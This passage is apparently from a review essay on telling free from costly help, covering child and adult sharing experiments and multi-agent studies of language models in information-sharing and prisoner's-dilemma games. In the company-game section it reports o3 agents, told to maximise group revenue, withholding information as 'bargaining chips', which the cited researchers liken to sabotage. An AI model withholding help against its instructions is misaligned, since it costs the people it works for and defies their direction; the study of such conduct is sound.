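On average, people gave less when giving was more expensive. But someone who followed the formula with a fixed weight would give all her tokens when the price was below her weight and none when it was above. Only 11 of the 176 people behaved exactly as a weight of 1 implies, giving everything when tokens were worth more to the partner and keeping everything when tokens were worth more to themselves. Another 40 never gave anything.

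The formula fails altogether for another 25 people, who always made the two payoffs equal. With 40 tokens worth 1 point each to the giver and 3 to the partner, a person who wants equality passes on 10 tokens, and both get 30 points. If the values are reversed, she has to pass on 30 tokens to reach the same result. She therefore gives three times as many tokens when each point for the partner requires her to give up nine times as many of her own. Costly help from such a person is good evidence that she will give up points for equality, but it doesn't show that she will do so for just any benefit to the partner.

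GARP, in the paper's title, is a test of whether a person's choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. All but three of the 176 students passed it or came very close. Their preferences were stable but differed a great deal from one person to another.

The formula also implies that only the ratio of cost to benefit, *c*/*b*, should matter, so doubling both should not change anybody's decision. *Currency value moderates equity preference among young children* (Blake and Rand, 2010) provides a test with 288 children aged 3 to 6 at a museum in Boston. Each child received ten identical stickers, either of their favourite kind or of their least favourite, and could put any number of them in an envelope for another child, who would come the next day. A box over the table let the child divide the stickers without anyone watching.

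At every age, children who gave any stickers gave about half of their least favourites but only 40 per cent of their favourites. The researchers had told them that the recipient was a child of the same sex, who in this group would probably have similar tastes. If so, giving a favourite sticker meant a greater loss for the giver but also a greater gain for the recipient, and the loss relative to the gain was roughly the same for both kinds of sticker. Blake and Rand think it more plausible that the children weighed their liking for equal shares against how much they valued the stickers, without considering how much the recipient would like them.

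They note that earlier experiments with adults found little difference in giving when the sum at stake rose from 10 to 100 dollars. The ratio may therefore describe adults better than it does young children, at least for modest sums.

About 40 per cent of the 3-year-olds gave something, compared with about 80 per cent of the 6-year-olds. The youngest children were much more generous with stickers than children of a similar age in Switzerland had been with sweets. Blake and Rand suggest that children may value sweets more than stickers, and that giving up some of ten items may be easier than giving up one of two. They also suggest that children who only have to choose a card may consider only their own sweets. Experiments with other items or options could therefore find that costly sharing starts at a different age.

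### Refusing help that would put the partner ahead

By the formula, anyone who refuses free help has a weight of zero or less, but the same person can have a positive weight in one situation and a negative one in another. At ages 7–8, 60 per cent of the Swiss children gave the partner a free sweet when it made them equal (the prosocial game) and withheld one when it would have put the partner ahead (the envy game). The proportion who gave the partner as much as possible in both games fell from 43 per cent at ages 3–4 to 16 per cent at ages 7–8. A researcher who ran only the envy game would have concluded that children become less kind with age, and one who ran only the prosocial game would have concluded the opposite.

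Economists call this pattern inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs whichever side is ahead. It is easily confused with a wish to stay ahead of the partner, because both lead people to refuse help that would put the partner in front. Häger (2010), in *Envy and Altruism in Children*, distinguished the two motives in an experiment with German schoolchildren aged 7 to 10. Each child could take 5 sweets and leave the partner 3, or take 6 and leave the partner 8. The difference was 2 sweets either way, so a child who disliked inequality regardless of who was ahead had no reason to take 5 instead of 6.

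Yet 35 of the 110 children took the 5 sweets. Helping would have earned them one more sweet and the partner five more. Its cost was therefore −1, and refusing it implies a weight of −0.2 or less. When asked why, 23 per cent of these 35 children mentioned envy, 37 per cent gave no answer and 26 per cent made an excuse. Other children chose between 6 sweets for themselves with 3 for the partner, and 5 with 8 for the partner. Häger reports that a considerable fraction of them gave up one sweet so that the partner would get five more, which shows a weight of at least 0.2.

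Some adults will also pay to keep a partner from getting too far ahead. In the last session of Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 34 students received fixed numbers of tokens and decided how much each token would be worth, up to 10 cents. When a student had 10 tokens and the partner had 130, lowering the value from 10 cents to 6 would cost the student 40 cents and the partner $5.20. Eight of the 34 students lowered the value in at least one case, mostly when the partner had more tokens. Although this cost them very little, 88 per cent of all choices in the session were for the full 10 cents.

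Charness and Rabin model these differences by letting the weight a person puts on the partner's payoff depend on who is ahead. Participants who were ahead put a large weight on it. Those who were behind put almost none on it, though their average weight was not clearly negative. A small positive weight explains why about half the participants would give up 25 units to raise a partner's payoff from 400 to 750, even though both started at 400.

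Each theory was tested on the choices where it allowed only one of the two options. In games where the partner made no move, the theory that people want both parties to do well, especially whoever is worse off, correctly predicted 87 per cent of these choices. The theory that people dislike inequality correctly predicted 46 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two theories make predictions about different sets of choices, but it counts against inequality aversion as the main explanation of adults' choices.

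Güth, Levati and Ploner (2009), in *Making the World a better Place*, came to a similar view after giving proposers a wider range of free ways to help. In their generosity game, the proposer always received 6 euros and decided how much the partner would get. When proposers could choose any whole number from 1 to 11 euros, 15 of the 32 gave 11, and 10 gave 6, the same amount they received themselves. Only 2 gave the minimum of 1.

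This is a stronger test than the children's cards because it has eleven options. If selfish proposers choose at random, only about 9 per cent of them will give the maximum. The 47 per cent who gave it are therefore much better evidence of concern than the same share would be with two options. Güth (2010), in *The Generosity Game and calibration of inequity aversion*, concludes that the results so far cast doubt on inequality aversion as the dominant motive.

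Most adults let the partner get more than they did when they lost nothing by it, but most 7-year-olds did not. Age may explain the difference, but the adults were also university students playing for money. Güth and colleagues cite earlier evidence that economics and business students care more than others about the total payoff and less about equality. Most of the participants in Barcelona studied these subjects, compared with only about 8 per cent in the generosity game. Giving the maximum was still the most common choice in that game, so the students' training can't be the whole explanation.

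An experimenter who wants to test for indifference using free help should therefore choose options that leave the helper with at least as much as the partner. Güth and colleagues ran a version in which the proposer got 6 euros and could give the partner 1 to 5 euros. Proposers had little reason to hold back out of envy, and 21 of the 32 gave the full 5 euros. The other 11 gave less, although giving more would have cost them nothing and still left them ahead.

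### How the partner has behaved

Negotiators have usually seen something of how the other side behaves before they decide whether to help. Charness and Rabin studied the effect of this with games in which the partner could either take a fixed outcome or let the chooser decide between 400 each and 750 for the partner. Giving the partner 750 was free for the chooser in some games and cost her 25 in others. She chose before learning what the partner had done, knowing that her choice would count only if the partner had let her decide.

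| What the partner gave up to let her choose | Free help | Help at a cost of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the partner had no move | 69% | 48% and 50% |
| An outcome worth 725 to 800 to the partner and nothing to her | 94% | 38%, 38% and 39% |
| 550 for each of them | 67% | 7% and 18% |

In the middle row, the partner had treated the chooser well by passing up an outcome that would have left her with nothing. Almost everyone then gave free help, no longer minding that it put the partner ahead. But the partner's kindness did not increase costly help, which was if anything less common than when the partner had no move.

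In the bottom row, the partner had turned down an equal split, presumably hoping to receive 750. That split would have given the chooser more than she could now get. The share of choosers who gave free help hardly changed, but the share who gave costly help fell from about half to 7 per cent in Barcelona and 18 per cent in Berkeley, although helping cost only 25 units. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal", meaning that people stop making sacrifices for someone who is unwilling to make any.

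The free test alone would have shown almost none of this change. Two-thirds of the choosers still gave free help, so most of them apparently did not want to harm the partner, but their weight on the partner's payoff had fallen below 0.07. A different group of 22 to 48 people played each game, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the drop in costly help was large and similar in the two cities, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

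### Mistakes, hopes of a return and the wish to look good

Some people choose an option without meaning to. In the Swiss experiment, about 45 per cent of the children aged 7 and 8 gave up a sweet so that their partner could have one, but only about 35 per cent did this and also gave a sweet when it was free to do so. Roughly one child in ten therefore gave up a sweet for the partner in one game and refused to give one for free in another. Together, these choices imply that the child would rather have one sweet than two when the partner gets none. The games used different kinds of sweets, and some children may have preferred one kind to another, but a few of these choices were probably mistakes.

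Mistakes affect both kinds of test. If a fifth of a group picked cards at random, a tenth of the group would share without intending to, which is about the rate of sharing among the 3- and 4-year-olds. A tenth would also refuse free help without intending to. This is a serious problem for the free test, which is mainly used to identify people who refuse. Researchers can reduce it by repeating the choice with the options rearranged, since a person who is only confused is unlikely to refuse every time.

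The experimenter can also be wrong about what the payoffs are worth to participants. Some children in Häger's study said they were on a diet, were not hungry, did not like the sweets or were not allowed to eat them. These children may have lost nothing by giving up a sweet, so Häger repeated the analysis without them and found the same results.

People who hope for something in return may withhold free help as leverage or, in repeated play, give costly help. Fehr and colleagues used anonymous partners and single decisions to exclude such motives.

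The generosity game shows how strong self-interest can be when the partner can respond. In one version, the partner could reject the proposer's choice, leaving both with nothing. When the partner's payoff could be anything from 1 to 5 euros, 31 of the 32 proposers gave 5, compared with 21 when the partner had no veto. Half of the partners were prepared to reject 1 euro, so a proposer who offered that amount had an even chance of losing 6 euros. Giving more was free for the proposer and was the safest way to protect her own payoff.

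The wish to look good is harder to exclude, because people may care about the opinion of the experimenter or even of an anonymous partner. Suppose that appearing generous is worth *i* to the helper. The condition for helping then becomes

*w*·*b* + *i* ≥ *c*.

An agent with no concern for the partner will still give costly help if the value of making a good impression, *i*, is at least as large as the cost of helping, *c*. The value of a good impression also makes free help even weaker evidence of concern, since an agent that would slightly prefer the partner to do badly may still help in order to look good. Raising the cost helps to separate the motives, because a good impression is presumably worth only so much.

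The children may have been influenced in this way too. The experimenters knew what they chose, though they had promised the children that no other children, parents or teachers would find out. Fehr and colleagues accept that older children may have learned that teachers approve of equal shares, or may have come to care more about what other people think of them. Either would help explain why equal choices and costly sharing both became more common with age.

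Some researchers have addressed the problem with double-blind procedures, in which even the experimenter can't tell who gave what. Blake and Rand compare two experiments in which adults could give away part of a sum of money. In the ordinary one, about 20 per cent gave nothing and 20 per cent gave half. In the double-blind one, more than 60 per cent gave nothing and only 6 per cent gave half.

Participants in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave 23 per cent on average when a token was worth the same to both people, compared with 9 and 15 per cent in two double-blind experiments that the paper cites. The procedures also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that between a third and three-fifths of the giving depended on somebody being able to see it. A good deal of costly giving in laboratories may therefore not be due to concern for the partner. Without such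 concern, though, it is harder to explain why people still gave 9 to 15 per cent when nobody could identify them.

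## Language models that could share information at no cost

In the experiments with people, nobody told the participants to help. But people who set up language models as agents, whose text controls actions such as sending messages or files, can instruct them to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2026) tested whether that instruction is enough when helping costs the helper nothing.

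### Ten copies of one model

In each run, ten agents that use the same model play the staff of a fictional company for 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks open. Each task requires four pieces drawn at random. An agent that submits a task with all four pieces earns $10,000 and gets a new task.

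Each agent starts with about a tenth of the pieces of information, so it can rarely finish a task alone. A public directory lists who holds each piece. An agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes on its turn, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task and costs the sender nothing.

Each request is therefore an exchange between two agents. If one sends the other a sales figure, the recipient may be able to finish a task and earn $10,000, while the sender earns the same whether or not it shares the figure. All the agents are instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with one another to do so.

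The instruction amounts to a weight of 1 on the other agents' payoffs, since a dollar adds the same amount to the total whoever earns it. An agent with that weight would answer every request. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent to sharing, so the instruction is the only reason to share.

An indifferent agent would probably share very little, because it can refuse by doing nothing, whereas the Swiss children had to pick one of two cards. It could leave nearly every request unanswered without wanting the others to do badly, though Yadav and colleagues describe some of the models' behaviour as suggestive of competitive aims, and even as sabotage.

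### Output compared with perfect play

For comparison, Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that asks every listed holder for the pieces it lacks, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes the program two rounds, one to ask and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a run. The measured average was 204, because pieces spread during the game and agents later need to request fewer of them.

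The study calls this policy perfect play, but agents could beat it by sharing before anyone asks. Nothing limits how much an agent may send, so in the first round each could send all its pieces to everyone. Every agent could then submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of about 380. Agents reach the ceiling of 204 by answering requests promptly, and a fully cooperative team might score much higher.

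The table shows each model's average over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the number of tasks. A task is ready when the agent holds all four pieces.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
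| o3-mini | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 ± 8.7 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 ± 8.6 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate is above 100 per cent because the measure also counts pieces that agents sent without a request.

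OpenAI's o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the smaller and less capable o3-mini, a difference far too large to be chance. Yadav and colleagues also compared each model's total output with its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. They found a correlation of 0.16 and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the comparison can't rule out a strong relationship. Total output also depends on more than willingness to help.

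### Separating willingness from competence

A team of agents can produce little because its members don't send what others need, don ask for what they need themselves, or don't submit what they have finished. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asks the listed holders for every missing piece of information in each round, and the agents only have to send the pieces and submit tasks, so low output can't be due to a failure to ask. With automatic replies, the system truthfully answers every request, which rules out unwillingness to share.

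| Model | Share of ceiling, original game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

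Gemini 2.5 Flash shows why this is useful. Its output was poor in the original game but rose to 86.4 per cent of the ceiling when the system made the requests for its agents. The agents readily sent information when asked but were bad at requesting what they needed.

Yadav and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, finding that these models fail mainly at cooperation. All three did very well with automatic replies, so they evidently can ask and submit, but they did badly with automatic requests.

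That is a reasonable reading of o3's results, but withholding can't fully explain them. In the original game, o3's agents must have had all the pieces for about 77 tasks, but they submitted only 34. Submitting a ready task earns the agent $10,000 and adds the same amount to the total, so neither selfishness nor ill will explains why they didn't submit the rest. With automatic replies, they submitted every ready task. Automatic replies probably make the job easier as well as removing the chance to withhold, because agents that don't have to handle one another's requests have less to keep track of.

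Results from a different task suggest that o3 is good at exchanging information when its own success depends on it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two copies of a model the same maze, with about half the cells hidden on each copy's map, and required them to agree on every move, so neither could succeed alone. Most of the 32 models did much worse in pairs than when one copy had both maps, but o3 was among the strong collaborators. Its first message typically proposed a coordinate system and asked for the missing cells. The maze involves two agents and the company game involves ten, so the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in incentives, but o3's poor performance in the company game isn't due to a general inability to share information.

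In the original game, o3-mini agents answered 94.6 per cent of requests and completed 103 tasks. When the system made the requests instead, they answered 76.5 per cent and completed about 35. Simple unwillingness to share does not explain these results well, because an unwilling agent would have withheld information in both versions.

o3-mini's agents may have lost track of the game under a stream of requests that the system renewed every round. They submitted only 60.7 per cent of their ready tasks, down from 95.4 per cent. It is also possible that they shared in the original game because requests came with an offer of something in return, which the automatic requests presumably did not, but o3-mini's written reasoning hardly ever mentions leverage.

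Losses also compound when a task needs several pieces of information. If each of four requests has a 76.5 per cent chance of an answer, all four are answered only 34 per cent of the time. Agents can ask again, so this figure overstates the loss, but a modest number of unanswered requests can still reduce output a lot.

GPT-5-mini raises a similar problem. With automatic requests, its agents answered 65 per cent of requests, up from 45, but completed 38 tasks, down from 79. Greater unwillingness to answer can't explain that drop. A version that also submitted tasks automatically once they were ready would measure willingness more cleanly.

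The response rates are uncertain. In a comparison of shorter and longer games, Yadav and colleagues give o3-mini's rate in the standard 20-round game as 70.5 per cent instead of 94.6, and GPT-4.1-mini's as 15.8 instead of 77.0, although the numbers of completed tasks are the same. If the lower figure for o3-mini is right, its agents became slightly more responsive when the system made the requests, and the collapse in output is even harder to attribute to withholding. The rate also depends on more than willingness, since with 20 agents even the perfect-play program answered only 85 per cent of requests.

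### What the agents wrote before acting

Each agent had to explain its strategy in a note that the other agents could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about explicit withholding, leverage or bargaining power, and putting one's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for responses" because these may be innocent.

| Model | Notes with such phrases | Market terms per 1,000 words |
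|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0.9 |

One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and others planned to collect replies before sending anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents more often wrote about fulfilling requests first.

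o3's agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, so every delay in sharing information was a loss. Yet in their notes they sounded like negotiators who hold back free help as leverage. Holding back could make sense for a selfish agent, even in this game, because there are 20 rounds and an agent that gives away a piece of information loses the chance to trade it for another, if others are willing to trade.

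The notes support the diagnosis of deliberate withholding for o3 but count against it for o3-mini. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained the phrases. In the runs that produced these notes, its agents completed an average of 27 tasks, compared with 103 in the main results, but they didn't describe whatever went wrong as a strategy.

The agents' notes may not show what caused their behaviour. Yadav and colleagues accept that models may be rationalising choices they made for other reasons, but think the patterns are consistent enough to be meaningful. A phrase search also can't distinguish a plan to withhold from a remark that withholding would be pointless. And because agents see their own earlier notes, one mention of leverage can carry over into many later rounds, so o3's 39.3 per cent may reflect fewer separate decisions.

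The setting may also have encouraged bargaining. The prompt places the agents in a company and shows them a board with every agent's revenue in dollars, although Yadav and colleagues write that the environment has no market mechanics or financial framing. An agent could easily treat this setting as a contest in which helping a colleague would lower its own rank.

Such cues may matter more when a choice is free, because the payoffs give no reason to ignore them. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) supports this with an experiment on 15 models. Eight agents, sorted into two arbitrarily named groups, allocated points over ten rounds. The paper attributes most of an apparently large group effect to the allocations costing the agents nothing.

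### Three ways to get more sharing

Yadav and colleagues then made three separate changes to the original game. They explicitly instructed the agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. They paid the sender a $1,000 bonus, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it truthfully shared. They hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes. The table gives the change in completed tasks.

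| Model | Explicit procedure | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

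With the bonus, both agents gain when one helps the other, so even an agent that cares only about its own revenue should send whatever others ask for. The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. We would expect this if o3's agents had been indifferent, because an indifferent agent needs only a small incentive to help. If they had wanted the others to fail, a small bonus might not have been enough. However, the bonus wasn't negligible. A task needs up to four pieces from other agents, so the bonuses could add up to $4,000 to the $10,000 the task itself earned.

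Much of o3's improvement came from its agents submitting a larger share of their ready tasks. That share rose from 44.6 per cent without the bonus to 77.4 per cent with it, while the share of requests they answered rose from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent. By these figures, the number of ready tasks rose by about two-thirds, from 77 to 129. If the submission rate had stayed the same, output would have risen to about 58 tasks instead of 100. The bonus didn't reward agents for submitting tasks, so it must have changed more than their incentive to share. Perhaps they spent less effort on haggling and kept better track of their own work.

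The bonus may also have signalled to agents that the company wanted them to share, and it added to the revenue they were supposed to maximise. An agent that meant to follow the instruction but had misjudged how to do so would respond to the bonus just as a selfish agent would.

The results with the explicit procedure give some support to this explanation. The procedure left every payoff unchanged, yet it raised o3's output by 82.6 per cent and almost doubled GPT-5-mini's. The bonus raised GPT-5-mini's output by less than the procedure did, although it should have helped at least as much if the model's main problem had been a lack of incentive. The general instruction to cooperate evidently still allowed these models to bargain, which the specific instruction to send what others request partly prevented.

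Hiding information had mixed results. The researchers removed three things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. With five runs per condition, several of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 132 tasks to 112, but the second figure could be off by 22 in either direction. The large gains for o3 and GPT-5-mini from the bonus and the procedure are well outside the margins of error.

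A developer could also reward sharing during training and hope that the models keep sharing afterward. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models. Teams had to find the best option in a table of ratings, but each agent saw only part of the table. The reward for a message depended on how much it raised the probability of the correct option, given what the listeners knew. A message that raised the probability from a quarter to a half for each of two listeners earned one bit per listener, or two bits in total. Repeating a fact the listeners already knew earned no reward.

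After training, the models shared more of their private information, and all three improved on each of seven tasks they had not trained on. Those tasks involve collaborating on a problem, so the results don't show whether the models would keep sharing information if each had its own revenue to look after.

### Free help from newer models

The eight models in the company game all date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. The closest to a repetition is Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. An agent can either answer its own question for a reward or find out which option in another agent's case is unsafe so that it can warn that agent. Helping gives up the reward but earns the agent a share of the team's gains. The other agents followed a fixed script, and Malenfant varied the share so that helping left the agent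 slightly worse off, equally well off, or slightly better off than answering its own question.

The table shows how often three models helped, out of 405 decisions in each condition. For comparison, the agent earned 0.35 for answering its own question.

| Model | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping is free | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
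| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

The three models helped at nearly the same rate when helping raised their own payoff, but when it left their payoff unchanged, their rates ranged from almost never to always. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved as if it were indifferent to helping and looked after its own task by default, and a gain of 0.05 for helping almost completely reversed its choice. The models answered nearly all of Malenfant's questions about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference.

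Malenfant gave the agents a private objective, whereas Yadav and colleagues told theirs to maximise the group's revenue. Unlike o3's refusals, Nemotron-3 Ultra's therefore didn't go against its instructions. Nemotron might well have helped every time if the prompt had asked it to. Claude Opus 4.8 needed no such request when helping was free, but when helping meant a loss of only 0.05, it helped in about one decision in seven.

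## Language models in games where cooperating is costly

A standard game makes the cost of helping explicit. Two players each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to pay *c* so that the other gets *b*, where *b* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 2 and *b* = 5, the payoffs are:

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | (3, 3) | (−2, 5) |
| A doesn't pay | (5, −2) | (0, 0) |

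Whatever the other player does, A and B each get 2 more by not paying, so paying in a single round is always costly help. Yet each gets 3 if both pay and 0 if neither does. Economists call this kind of two-player social dilemma a prisoner's dilemma.

### Patience as a reason to pay

Now suppose the game repeats indefinitely, and both players pay each round until one fails to, after which neither pays again. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can represent the player's patience or the chance of another round.

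A player who keeps paying gets *b* − *c* in every round, which is worth

(*b* − *c*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

A player who stops gets *b* this round and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which means δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

In the example, δ must be at least 0.4. If it is 0.5, continuing to pay is worth 6 and stopping is worth 5.

The ratio *c*/*b* is also the smallest weight on the partner's payoff at which an agent will pay in a single round. An agent that ignores the future but puts a weight of 0.4 on its partner's payoff will therefore pay, and so will a selfish agent with a δ of 0.4 whose partner follows the rule. An agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on its partner's payoff needs a δ of only about 0.22. An agent that pays to help in repeated play may therefore be doing so out of patience, not concern for the other player.

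A known last round helps to distinguish patience from unselfishness, because a patient but selfish player has no reason to give up any payoff when no rounds follow. If both players are selfish and foresee that neither will make a sacrifice in the last round, they have no reason to make one in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length was announced to the players. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 56 and 57 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 per cent and stayed above half through round nine, but never cooperated in round ten. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round.

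Gemini 3 Pro behaved as we would expect of a patient agent with no concern for its partner. Patience can't easily explain what the Claude models did. Concern for their partners might, but Affonso accepts that these models may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

A player may also cooperate because it believes the other player will choose the same way. If A thinks B's probability of paying is higher by *s* when A pays, paying looks worthwhile when *s*·*b* ≥ *c*, even in a single round between selfish players. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because A's choice doesn't cause B's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave nine models a score for how similar the other player was to them, and found that a high score could induce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The size of the effect varied drastically between models.

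### Contracts and mediators

A contract can make paying worthwhile without any of these motives. Suppose both players sign an enforceable agreement that anyone who doesn't pay must hand the other a fine of more than *c*. With a fine of 3, the payoffs become:

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |
| A doesn't pay | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

A now gets 1 more by paying, whatever B does. In general, a player who pays gains the fine minus *c*. Paying is no longer costly help compared with the player's best alternative. The fine creates no new money, and nobody collects it if both players pay.

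A mediator can achieve the same result without moving money between the players. Each player may delegate its decision to the mediator, which follows a public rule. It pays on behalf of both players if both delegate, and doesn't pay if only one does. Delegating never leaves a player worse off than deciding for itself. If the other player also delegates, both get 3, and if not, the mediator makes the choice a selfish player would have made.

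Neither arrangement guarantees cooperation. If A expects B to reject the contract, A loses nothing by rejecting it too, and they then play the original game.

### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared how well such arrangements work on language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The prompt told every model to maximise its own points. The models played four games, and the costs and gains below assume that the other players cooperate:

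| Game | What cooperating means | Cost to the cooperator | Gain to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Paying 1 so that the other gets 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Naming a price of 5 instead of undercutting the other seller with 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Trust game | Sharing the returns on the other player's investment | 10 | 10 |
| Public goods game, three players | Putting 1 unit into a pot that grows by half and pays out equally | 0.5 | 0.5 each |

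In the trust game, the investor also decides how much to invest. That choice costs it something only if its partner keeps the returns.

The researchers ran every combination of models three times, and each model made more than 8,500 decisions. With no arrangement in place, all the models except GPT-4o almost always defected (chose not to cooperate). GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

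An agent told to maximise its own points should defect in a single-round game, so these results provide little evidence of how the models would behave under other instructions. They are a better test of whether the models can identify when cooperating would earn them more.

Under repetition, each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and players could see the last three rounds. By the formula, a selfish player in this prisoner's dilemma needs a δ of at least 0.5 to cooperate, so 0.8 is enough. Under reputation, players met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, all the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning design.

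The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent is what the players would get if everyone defected and 100 per cent is what they would get if everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | All four, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
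| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | 41% | 17% | not available |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | 36% | 10% | not available |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Contracts had the largest advantage in the public goods game, where each player faces two others. Once a good contract is in force, a player only has to see that it earns more by cooperating. Under repetition, it has to predict how the others will react, and a single defector can ruin the outcome for everyone.

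Reputation did badly because players gained almost nothing from a good record. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human cooperation fell from 56.1 per cent with fixed partners to 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones, but most of the open-source models tested didn't respond this way.

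If patience explained the models' cooperation, they should cooperate more when future rounds are more likely, at least near the threshold where cooperating becomes worthwhile. Tewolde and colleagues varied this chance between 70 and 90 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and found no clear effect under repetition. That is consistent with the theory, since both figures are well above the 50 per cent threshold. But under the simpler form of reputation, average payoffs fell as future rounds became more likely. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also reports that language models' cooperation rates hardly change with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. Some models may therefore cooperate in repeated games out of habit, without taking future rounds into account at all.

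In the original games, GPT-4o tended to cooperate, which raised its partners' payoffs and lowered its own, so selection removed it from the population. When the games were repeated, or included mediators or contracts, the models that cooperated with each other earned the most, and those that failed to cooperate became rare.

Contracts didn't always benefit everyone who signed them. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates. These averages are very uncertain, but a contract can raise the total while leaving one of the parties worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

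### Building institutions or training dispositions

An agent that pays only under a contract gives no costly help, because the contract has removed the cost. Selfish and generous agents would both pay under the contract, so paying doesn't show what an agent would do without one. The partner still receives the 5 units, so somebody who cares only about the result may call the agent cooperative.

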